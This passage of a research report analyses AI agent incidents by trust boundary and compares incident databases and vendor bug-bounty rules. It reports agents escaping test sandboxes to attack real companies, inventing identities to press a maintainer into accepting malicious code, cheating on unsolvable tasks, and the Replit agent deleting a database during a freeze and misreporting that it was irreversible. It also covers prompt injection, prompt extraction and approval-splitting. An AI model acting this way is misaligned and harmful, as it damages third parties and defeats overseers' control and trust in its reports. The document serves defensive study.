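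| An internal research model | A company whose online application Claude broke into, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

The failure began at the runtime–host boundary, where a wrong setting made the check faulty. Someone could have tested the connection before the first run. The prompt then included an unverified assurance, which Claude used to explain away evidence that the targets were real. In *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) advises schools that buy AI tools to check the network settings rather than rely on a vendor's statement that a tool has no internet access.

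Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed and that each task has a solution. It also built a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment before they run. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found more misconfigurations that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

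Anthropic also now says testers should write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. This change is harder to derive from the boundary record. It is a good change because a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real companies as fictional, and an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. But an instruction only works if the model obeys it, and METR's requests that o3 not cheat had no clear effect.

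### When an instruction is the only limit

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live production database. It did so during a code freeze, when no changes to the system were allowed, and despite repeated instructions not to make any. According to Cisco, the agent then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Kumar and colleagues record the case as real data loss. No attacker was involved, and the agent did not have to bypass any technical barrier because it already had the access it needed.

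This is a boundary failure because a crossing counts as a trust boundary even if nothing guards it. The code freeze changed the rules for the crossing from the agent to the live database, but no software enforced the new rules. The case therefore goes under agent–tool with a missing check, since the agent had more access to the database than its task allowed. The repair is to remove the agent's permission to change the database until the freeze ends.

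Cisco labels the case excessive agency, and the controls it lists for that label lead to the same repair. The boundary record adds a second crossing, from the agent back to the user, who had only the agent's word that the data was gone. The user needs a way to check the backups without asking the agent. Under Cisco's rules, a verified rollback can remove a label based on the outcome, but the breach of authority stays on the record.

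The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a more difficult case, a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. In the most serious attempt, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

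No agent broke out of its sandbox, and AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. As in the Replit case, the nearest label is agent–tool with a missing check. AISI's repairs fit that label fairly well, since it is building finer network controls and adding monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action during a test.

But the two cases need different safeguards, even though they share a label. During a code freeze, software can reject every change to the database. Network monitoring software can stop an agent from writing to a public code site, but if the agent needs to write there for its task, a network rule can't block dishonest proposals while allowing honest ones. That requires a judgment about what the agent is trying to do, which might come from the agent itself, a second model or a person.

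This suggests a reasonable test for whether "boundary" is still a meaningful label when only the model enforces it. Could ordinary software have separated the forbidden action from the permitted ones at that point? If so, the label helps designers find a repair. Otherwise, it mostly records that they relied on the model's judgement, and they should look for repairs in training, supervision and the choice of tasks. The Replit case passes easily, but AISI's passes only in part, because blocking all contact with outsiders would also block some legitimate work.

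### Bad infrastructure or bad behaviour

People disagree about what caused these incidents. Some blame the infrastructure, meaning the networks, services and settings around the model. In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, also attributes them to misconfigured test environments.

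Miner sorts the year's reports of escaped AI into four types and places the weak point in infrastructure for three of them. One type comes from Pillar Security, which found that several coding assistants could cause harm without leaving their sandboxes, because a trusted program outside later acted on files they had written. A boundary label is very helpful for these flaws because the program that needs repair is outside the sandbox, so a stronger sandbox wouldn't fix them.

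Miner's reading of the OpenAI case is less convincing. Miner writes that the sandbox walls held and that the weakness was in the package service. But OpenAI's technical report records that on 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. Even if every wall had held, a flaw in the service wouldn't explain why hundreds of agents used it to attack another company.

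The other side blames the models' readiness to pursue a goal by means nobody had authorised. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task. By the end of August, Anthropic had moved towards this view. It still described a failure of operational security, but added that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

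The boundary label clearly supports the first side. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents are both classified as runtime–host with a faulty check, even though OpenAI's agents searched for unknown flaws and used them to get out, while Claude went through a connection that people had left open.

| Case | Boundary label | Did the agents know they were out of bounds? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Runtime–host, faulty | Yes, in many transcripts |
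| Anthropic, April–July 2026 | Runtime–host, faulty | Not at first, and they responded differently once they had evidence |
| AISI, July 2026 | Agent–tool, missing | Unclear |
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent–tool, missing | They had repeated instructions not to make changes |

AISI's figures provide some evidence that the rate of out-of-scope action depends on the model. Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. All seven models had internet access, so that can't explain the difference. But the runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and AISI's summary doesn't show how those prompts were distributed across the models.

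There is also good evidence that agents' surroundings affect their behavior. In OpenAI's runs of ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks were never solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Checking that each task had a solution might therefore have prevented much of the cheating, without any change to the network or the models. But AISI's experience suggests that this wouldn't be enough, since some of its agents exceeded their permitted limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

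When OpenAI also tested its models with the standing instructions and software that accompany them in real products, their tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. This result is preliminary, and OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the drop. Anthropic's Siren study, published in November 2026, likewise found that simple deployment measures greatly reduced how often models reached outside.

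These results make the dispute less sharp. A model's readiness to go out of bounds depends on what it has learned (including from rewarded cheating), what its instructions say and whether its task is possible. Sealing the network is still the most dependable fix for the owner of one test environment, because it should work whatever the model is inclined to do. A developer whose model runs in thousands of other people's environments can't seal them all, so for that developer fixing the model's behaviour matters more.

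Some of the disagreement also comes from what each investigation covered. Greenblatt explains that the agreement with OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood team to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The effectiveness of the safeguards was out of scope, so the team could hardly have concluded that weak safeguards were the main cause. Anthropic published its first account within ten days of finding the incidents, before it had studied the models' reasoning in depth, and the company had an interest in finding a cause that it could fix quickly.

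A boundary record could have one more entry, stating whether the agent had evidence that its action was out of bounds and what it did next. For OpenAI's agents, that entry would point to changes in training that "runtime–host, faulty" doesn't suggest. It would often be hard to fill in, though. Anthropic has its models' written reasoning and is still trying to establish how far they understood that they were on the real internet. An outside analyst will usually have much less evidence.

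## What incident databases and literature reviews show

OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about their agents' break-ins for outsiders to work out which trust boundaries the agents crossed. Most AI failures are documented only in a few news articles or a short security notice. Incident databases collect many of these accounts and might show whether boundary labels also work on ordinary failures, but at present little of the information needed to apply the labels is public.

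### What the general databases record

The AI Incident Database gathers public reports of AI failures and groups reports of the same event into one record. Researchers have since added several sets of labels to these records. From June 2022 to June 2024, staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, labelled nearly 300 incidents. CSET then discontinued the work.

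CSET's labels mainly describe the harm and its setting. The field guide, AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, lists fields for the sector, the people affected, how independently the system operated, what kind of data it took in and whether it was interacting with another AI. For the leaked hospital tender, a coder could enter a construction firm, an assistant working without oversight, and text as the input. No field records whose text it was or what the assistant checked before acting on it, so that information would appear only if the coder added it to the notes.

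The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) comes closer to classifying failures by trust boundary because it covers technical causes. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor apply it to a case in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police then arrested him. The GMF labels for the cause are distributional bias and limited training data. The label closest to describing a trust boundary is "Unsafe Exposure or Access", which the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists as a known cause of 47 incidents. But this label doesn't identify which two parts of the system were involved or which one relied on the other.

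GMF also shows how uncertain such labels are when outsiders assign them. Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential". In roughly the first 12% of the database, about half the labels were only "potential", even though the annotators were PhD-level researchers and engineers. Pittaras and McGregor explain that outsiders nearly always know what a system was for but seldom know exactly why it failed. A boundary label would probably be even harder to assign, since it requires knowing what one component checked before relying on another.

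The OECD's monitor relies on news articles and has no field for how a failure came about. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models classify an event as an "incident" if it caused harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could have. Another model then uses the top three articles to fill in the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country. This happens when the event enters the monitor, which is usually too early to tell which trust boundary broke. For example, an entry based on the first reports of the Hugging Face intrusion could not have mentioned the flaw in OpenAI's package service, because OpenAI hadn't yet linked its agents to the attack.

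The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that applies five more taxonomies to the AI Incident Database's reports, again using a language model. One of them records whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when in the system's life it arose. An analyst could use these fields to distinguish the spying campaign from the Replit deletion, but not to identify a repair for either. The original reports in these databases sometimes contain enough detail to infer which trust boundary broke, but the labels don't.

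### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry to fill this gap for agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, vendors' reports, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record has a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. They held back another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source.

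The registry leaves out jailbreaks that produce only text, unless a concrete security or safety control failed. It therefore can't be used to test the schemes on ordinary chatbot jailbreaks, where the boundary label was least useful.

A record describes the system and how independently it acted, what set off the failure, whether the agent itself took the harmful action, and any safeguard or repair that the source mentions. The field for what set off the failure supplies part of a boundary record. Its eight values include indirect prompt injection, which suggests the content–agent boundary, and malicious component, which suggests the supply chain–organization boundary. But 113 records fall under "other", and the field covers only the start of a failure, so it would help an analyst find where an attack entered but not where the data left or which check should have stopped the attack.

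Kumar and colleagues also record how each failure became public and whether a real party suffered a consequence, which they call realised harm.

| How the failure became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure, with no adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

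The 92 failures without an adversary are especially useful for comparing the schemes, because they don't fit naturally into a list of attack techniques. The registry's own list of triggers includes "no-adversary autonomous action", but an engineer can learn from this only that nobody attacked. A boundary label can be more specific. In the Replit case, it identified the agent's unneeded permission to change the database.

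Comparing the registry's tables shows that 44 of these 92 records involve physical machines without generative AI. In another ten, the agent wasn't the one that acted, for example because a person acted on an AI's output. In the remaining 38, a generative AI system itself acted, with realised harm in 34. These 38 still matter because a test of agents can leave such failures out entirely. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test case involved text planted by an attacker. A developer who tested only against InjecAgent could miss an agent's tendency to run destructive commands unprompted.

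### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. The registry contains only disclosed failures, so the share of all agent failures that cause harm may differ. Calculating how often agents fail or cause harm would also require the number of times people ran them, including the runs in which nothing went wrong.

The 24% share of records with realised harm depends heavily on how much researchers publish. Of the 336 records, 242 were responsible disclosures or demonstrations, and only three of those involved realised harm. If researchers had published half as many of these, the share would have been about 37% without any agent behaving differently. One research website supplied 75 of the records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises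 it to 40%.

The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This gap doesn't by itself show that autonomy is dangerous, because many of the assistant records are researchers' disclosures, while the autonomous ones include far more real attacks and accidents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry to give each group the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. The adjustment relies on some very small groups, so it doesn't show that autonomy has no effect.

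In a count of harm by trust boundary, content–agent failures would probably look fairly harmless next to agent–tool failures. Many reported prompt injections are researchers' demonstrations, while agent–tool failures include accidents with real losses. A company that set its priorities from such a count could neglect prompt injection just because researchers had reported so much of it before criminals used it.

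Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells agent-security products and that this conflict of interest could affect what they collected and how they coded it. Such a company benefits if agent failures look common. The researchers repeatedly warn against reading the registry as evidence that failures are common, which is reassuring, but others should still check the coding.

### Sorting the records by technique

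The registry also includes labels from a widely used list of ten risk categories for agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guides, released the list in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the categories as a response to real incidents. Kumar and colleagues wrote a rule for applying each category to their records.

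| OWASP category | Evidence the registry requires | What the category mainly identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent | Technique |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool unsafely | Technique |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone abuses credentials or delegated rights | Technique |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A plugin, package or model is hostile or compromised | Boundary |
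| Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it shouldn't have been able to | Result |
| Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored text affects later behaviour | Technique and boundary |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters a message between agents | Boundary |
| Cascading failures | A fault spreads beyond its origin | Result |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | A person acts on deceptive or incorrect output | Boundary |
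| Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully outside its authorised scope | Agent's behaviour |

The categories overlap a great deal. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 labels to the 451 records within the list's scope, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 records have more than one label. The overlap follows from the definitions, as the last column suggests. If a hostile email gets an assistant to misuse its mail tool, both "goal hijack" and "tool misuse" are correct, because the first describes how the failure began and the second describes what the assistant did next.

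Some of the overlap also comes from the coding method. The curator had already labelled many of the records, and the rules then added every further category the evidence supported. Allowing only one category per record would have prevented the overlap but lost information.

Overlap between categories is a weak argument for switching to boundaries, because an incident can also have more than one originating boundary. SolarWinds had three and EchoLeak had two. Unlike the OWASP list, the boundary scheme has a rule for separating origins from later effects. That rule would help with "cascading failures", a category that records the spread of a fault but not where to stop it. Nobody has applied the boundary scheme to the registry, so there is no figure to compare with 2.14.

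The registry can also link a record to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft wrote in 2020 with 11 other organisations and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Kumar and colleagues made these links optional and don't treat a missing link as evidence that no attack technique was involved. ATLAS is useful for building a detector, but less useful after a failure that involved no attacker.

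OWASP's separate list for language-model applications shows that practitioners' concerns can differ from the incident record. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, the project collected 7,714 incident records for the August 2026 edition, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%. Prompt injection stayed in first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The voters may be overestimating the risk. The records may also undercount injections, because victims may not notice them or may report only the stolen data, which would put the incident in another category.

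### What the databases would need to record

None of this shows which scheme leads to better repairs, and the registry lacks the data to determine it. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held or failed. The agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487. Companies rarely report attacks that their safeguards stopped, so even a complete set of published failures would make safeguards look worse than they are.

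The following fields would make a comparison possible.

| Field to add | What it would make possible | Who could usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Each crossing, its direction and what passed | Finding the originating boundary | The developer, sometimes an outside researcher |
| The check at each crossing and what a pass established | Telling missing, faulty and insufficient checks apart | The developer |
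| What enforced the check, and what wrote its rules | Separating fixed software from a model's judgement | The developer |
| The tools and permissions the agent had at the time | Testing whether least privilege would have helped | The developer or the customer |
| The repair and its date | Comparing each label's suggested fix with the applied one | The developer |
| Whether the failure or a close variant came back | Judging whether the repair worked | The developer, or researchers who retest it |
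| Legitimate work that the repair blocked | Judging whether the repair was worth its cost | The customer |

Developers would have to supply most of this information, and they have reasons to withhold it. Describing a faulty check can help the next attacker, and a plaintiff can use an admission that the agent had far more access than it needed. GMF's "known" and "potential" markers would be worth copying, so that readers don't mistake an outsider's guess about a check for the developer's finding.

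An AI incident database could also include information that aviation already collects. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to an aviation system that classifies the causes of accidents at four levels, including an organisation's processes and unsafe supervision. OpenAI's decision in June to let its test continue would fit under supervision. The aviation system also draws on formal reports, which cover near misses and give far more detail than news articles.

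A database with better fields would show whether repairs at the originating boundary last longer than repairs elsewhere. Evidence on this currently comes from a few case studies. The database still couldn't prove that a label caused a better repair, because companies that keep good boundary records may also have better engineers.

### Which boundaries researchers study

Literature reviews can also use boundary labels to find neglected parts of a system. Chen and colleagues assigned a main boundary to each of the 50 papers in their review. The content–agent boundary was the most common, with 17 papers, followed by agent–tool with eight. Only two papers covered the supply chain, and both were about conventional software.

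These figures reflect what researchers chose to study, so a small number of papers on a boundary doesn't show whether it is safe or dangerous. Prompt injection is easy to test in a simulated office, while testing a poisoned plugin requires a registry, a publisher and an organisation that installs it. The counts can still help someone choose a research project. Eight of the ten benchmarks in the review concern the content–agent boundary, and none measures how quickly a system recovers after an attack.

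The coding also shows a problem with the boundaries themselves. Chen and colleagues list seven, but 17 of the papers in their table, a third of the total, carry other labels, such as "ecosystem-wide" and "agent–agent". That is as many papers as in the largest category on the list. The user–agent and planning–execution boundaries appear to have no papers. Leaving out jailbreak studies partly explains the lack of user–agent papers, but the lack of planning–execution papers is harder to explain, because that boundary is supposed to be central to how agents work. If Chen and colleagues needed labels outside their own list this often, other coders will probably struggle with it too.

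Chen and colleagues also compared 12 defences against ten properties that a secure agent platform should have. Eleven of the defences control how the agent uses its tools, though three do so only partly. Two limit what running code can reach, one checks where components came from, and none protects the agent's stored memory.

The count for memory is zero partly because of which defences they compared. Their 50 papers include a defence against memory poisoning, but the comparison omits it and includes a report on Google's Gemini defences instead. Even with that defence included, the count would be only one in 13, which is very few given that a single poisoned note can affect every later session. However, counting by technique would have revealed the same gap, since "memory poisoning" is a standard category on lists of attacks.

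### Microsoft's list after a year of attacks

Microsoft's red team, whose staff attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a list of agent failures in April 2025. The list classified failures as security or safety failures, and as new to agents or already known from other AI systems. The team revised it in June 2026, after 12 months of testing deployed agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven additions, most of which fit an existing trust boundary.

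| Added failure | Nearest boundary |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | Supply chain–organization |
| Goal hijacking | Usually content–agent |
| False claims of authority between agents | User–agent or content–agent, depending on the sender's real authority |
| Visual attacks on agents that operate a screen | Content–agent |
| Misleading material planted early in a session | Content–agent |
| Abuse of plugins and tool protocols | Supply chain–organization or agent–tool |
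| Disclosure of the agent's tools and design | User–agent, from agent to user |

This suggests that a list of boundaries needs fewer updates than a list of attacks. It isn't a fair test, though, because Chen and colleagues drew up their boundaries in March 2026, when most of these attacks were already known. A single boundary can also cover failures that need different defenses. Text hidden in an image and misleading material planted early in a session would both count as content–agent failures, but monitoring the whole session, which Microsoft recommends for the planted material, would do little about the hidden text.

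The red team's most consistent success was getting past human approval. Sometimes it wore people down with requests, and sometimes it split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Adding a confirmation step in response to a boundary label, as in the office assistant case, may therefore not be enough. Microsoft recommends writing the approval request from the actual tool calls, so that the person approving an action doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of it. The company gives no counts, only descriptions such as "very high frequency", so its findings can't show how often ordinary attackers would succeed.

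### Whether coders agree

Labels can't reliably guide repairs if people label the same failure differently. Researchers have published agreement figures for several taxonomies, but none of these figures measures agreement on which trust boundary failed.

| What the coders judged | Coders and cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes in multi-agent systems (2025 taxonomy) | Three annotators, a small sample of runs | Kappa 0.88 |
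| Communication failures between agents | Human annotators | Jaccard 0.82 for broad categories, 0.73 for detailed ones |
| Whether agents had confirmed the facts they shared | Four experts | Kappa 0.398 |
| Severity of harm | Two experts, 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| Risk level under the EU's AI Act | Two experts, 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.56 |

The second row comes from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the third from *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), and the last two from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Jaccard agreement is the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that either used. Unlike kappa, it doesn't correct for chance agreement, so 0.82 on one measure isn't comparable with 0.88 on the other.

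The 0.88 shows that coders can agree closely on how agents fail. But the researchers repeatedly checked agreement and revised the 14 categories, and the coders had detailed records of each run. Incident databases have neither advantage. The 0.398 is probably a better guide to how well coders would agree on boundary labels, because deciding whether an agent confirmed a fact is much like deciding whether a check took place. It is also close to the 0.37 that Truong-Le and colleagues' coders reached on where a safeguard sits.

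MIT's low figure for severity suggests that content labels can be unreliable too. People may agree that an incident involved leaked data but disagree about how bad it was. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, ten per incident, but only two people gave them. The figure for the EU's AI Act is based on only ten ratings, so one changed answer could shift it noticeably.

Language models could make incident coding cheaper, but they don't remove the disagreement. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models sometimes attributed the same failure to different causes, even when given identical outputs and definitions. In MIT's pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two experts on all five taxonomies, but only after the researchers had refined its instructions on the same ten incidents.

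The registry has no figure for how often its coders agreed. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly don't count this as independent coding. CSET had two people label each incident independently, but the database's taxonomy pages don't include an agreement figure. Chen and colleagues, who had only one coder, recommend that future reviews have a second person independently code a random 20% of the sample. For the registry, that would be about 97 records, which would take one person roughly a week at the 20 to 30 minutes per incident that GMF's annotators needed.

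## How vendors decide which AI flaws to repair

The label a software vendor gives a new report can determine whether engineers repair the flaw and whether the person who found it gets paid, whereas researchers' disagreements over how to label an old incident only affect a count. Microsoft has published rules that sort Windows flaws by boundary since 2018, and they show how such labels work in daily use.

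### Windows and its ten boundaries

Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance for a reported Windows flaw if the flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, by default, it only considers fixing the flaw in a later version of Windows.

Microsoft names ten security boundaries. One separates users, so that nobody can read or change another person's data without authorisation, and another separates virtual machines on the same computer. By default, anything Microsoft hasn't named doesn't count as a boundary. Microsoft explicitly excludes the separation between administrators and the kernel, the core of the operating system, because an administrator can already switch off security features and uninstall updates.

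By default, Microsoft doesn't repair bypasses of defence-in-depth features, which make attacks harder but have known limits in their design. One such feature is address space layout randomisation, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict where a program keeps things in memory. Microsoft reasons that a bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a real boundary or a trick such as social engineering. It does pay bounties for some bypasses.

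Windows security boundaries are a narrower category than trust boundaries as defined here, because Microsoft lists only the crossings it has committed to defend.

Whether a vendor treats a protection as a security boundary affects which flaws it fixes. One example is Windows User Account Control (UAC), which asks for permission before a program makes system-wide changes. According to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, UAC ran the limited user and the administrator under the same account, and people soon realised that it couldn't keep them apart. Microsoft downgraded it from a boundary to a feature, and fixing bypasses stopped being a priority. A public tool now lists 81 ways around UAC. Windows updates have closed some, but others still work on Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known bypasses.

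Microsoft's replacement for UAC, Administrator Protection, uses a separate hidden account for administrator tasks and always asks for confirmation. Microsoft meant it to be a boundary and invited James Forshaw of Project Zero to look for problems before release. He found nine ways past it, and Microsoft fixed them all. A follow-up by Google Project Zero (2026) traces five of them to UI Access, a part of Windows that had been a weakness in UAC for years.

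Putting a flaw out of scope can also discourage researchers from reporting it to the people who could fix it. Forshaw had long known of another possible way around UAC but had never found a practical use for it. He saw no point in reporting it because UAC wasn't classed as a boundary. The design of Administrator Protection then made the bypass usable.

This is the closest available case to a before-and-after test of a boundary label, and the label clearly influenced which flaws Microsoft repaired. But Microsoft changed the design at the same time, and the separate account made the new boundary defensible. Neowin reports that Google made one of the flaws public after Microsoft's first attempt failed to patch it properly. Microsoft also temporarily switched off the whole feature in December 2025 because of an unrelated compatibility problem.

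Under Forshaw's working definition of the boundary, an attack counted only if it avoided the confirmation prompt. This excluded attacks in which the user approves a prompt that doesn't match what the program is about to do. Microsoft's red team got past human approval of agents' actions in a similar way, so a company that treats the user's click as the boundary could miss many agent failures.

### Rules for AI flaws

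Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended its severity ratings to AI. Microsoft now rates a prompt injection Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating is Important. Microsoft always prioritises fixing flaws with either rating in online services. It assesses reports of harmful content separately, deciding only whether they are in scope and giving them no severity rating.

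Microsoft names its category after a technique, but the severity depends on whether the attacker reaches something that belongs to another user. This test resembles the Windows boundary between users, although the AI rules don't list named boundaries.

Google (2023) also published its first reward criteria for AI flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme Google launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* includes among its qualifying examples an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. The two accounts are consistent if Google pays for the harmful effect and not for the injection alone. According to SecurityWeek, the top rewards are $20,000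 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* link the type of repair to whether a flaw is labeled a security vulnerability or an abuse risk. A security vulnerability involves a loophole that "requires a fix". An abuse risk is often inherent to a useful feature, which Google would usually keep while adding protections against large-scale exploitation.

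In March 2026, OpenAI launched a separate bounty programme for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent at least half the time. It also accepts reports of other harmful agent actions if the harm is plausible and material. The public programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions.

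| | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Content reports, with no severity rating | Out of scope | Out of scope, apart from private campaigns |
| Prompt injection | Security flaw, if it has a security impact | Eligible for its effect, such as data theft | Safety report, if it works at least half the time |
| Harmful agent action with no attacker | No listed category | Probably excluded as an alignment issue | Safety report, if the harm is plausible and material |
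| What sets the severity or reward | Impact, and whether the victim must act | Impact and type of product | Not set out in the announcement |

OpenAI's threshold probably makes reports easier to verify, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 40% of the time would succeed at least once against 78% of victims if the attacker sent each of them three emails and the attempts were independent.

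Only OpenAI's rules clearly cover incidents like the Replit deletion, where an agent did damage without an attacker. OpenAI also sends reports of users exceeding their permissions to its security programme. Staff can move reports between the two programmes, so a researcher can report a problem without first deciding whether it is a safety failure or a security flaw.

### Which flaws vendors leave out

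*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 96 had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Those policies treated flaws in data access or authorisation as in scope in all 17 mentions, prompt injection in 10 of 14, and jailbreaks in 3 of 11. The counts are small, but vendors seem more willing to accept reports of unauthorised access than reports of a manipulated model.

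To explain their exclusions, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Google said it rejects jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. The first reason is about trust boundaries, since the attacker hasn't reached anyone else's data. The second is about how hard the repair is, which has nothing to do with whether a boundary failed.

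Boundary labels can direct large numbers of reports to the right team, but a vendor that draws its own boundaries can leave out the problems it finds hardest to fix. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 incidents involving 47 of those vendors. Most public incidents concerned content safety, whereas vendors concentrated on technical flaws.

Companies can still repair a flaw that is out of scope for a bounty. They handle many jailbreaks through hazard lists and classifiers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic is drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and that they are modelling it on a scoring system for ordinary software flaws. The scale would give companies a way to get jailbreaks repaired without deciding which boundary broke.

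### What 0DIN calls a boundary

0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, publishes a list called *Security Boundaries*, which has six headings, each with a severity.

| Heading | Severity | What it mainly names | Nearest boundary used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | Low | Result | User–agent, from agent to user |
| Prompt injection | Low to high | Technique | User–agent or content–agent |
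| Interpreter jailbreak | Medium | Technique and result | Agent–tool or runtime–host |
| Unbounded consumption | Medium | Result | User–agent |
| Content manipulation | High | Technique and result | Often supply chain–organization |
| Weights and layers disclosure | Severe | Result | None |

None of the headings identifies a crossing between two trust domains. 0DIN's "prompt injection" covers malicious instructions in user prompts, system messages and outside data. It also includes attacks that override a model's safety mechanisms, so many jailbreaks would fit. Its example is a user who poses as an administrator to see another customer's billing history. An engineer given only this heading wouldn't know whether to check the user's authority or restrict what instructions in a stranger's document can make the model do.

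The interpreter heading covers some unwanted agent actions, such as a coding assistant attacking other companies' systems from inside its container. But 0DIN describes these as actions that a researcher induces, so it has no obvious place for an agent that does the same thing unprompted.

### Four rejected reports about Copilot

0DIN rates extracting a model's standing instructions as a low-severity flaw, while Microsoft doesn't consider it a vulnerability at all. This difference mattered in January 2026, after the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft Copilot. According to TecnetOne, they included direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed Copilot's standing instructions. HackingPassion also lists a way to bypass Copilot's file-upload restrictions with base64 encoding and a way to run commands in its sandbox. Microsoft closed the cases because the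 findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

The published rule settles the question of the standing instructions, and Microsoft's ratings suggest why it rejected the others. Running commands inside a sandbox or getting a disguised file past an upload filter doesn't by itself give a user access to another user's data.

This report's boundary scheme would classify the upload differently. Copilot's check at the user–agent boundary let through a file it should have stopped, so the check was faulty even if nobody was harmed. In the sandbox case, the runtime–host boundary held unless the commands reached something outside it. Microsoft and Russell could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether these were vulnerabilities.

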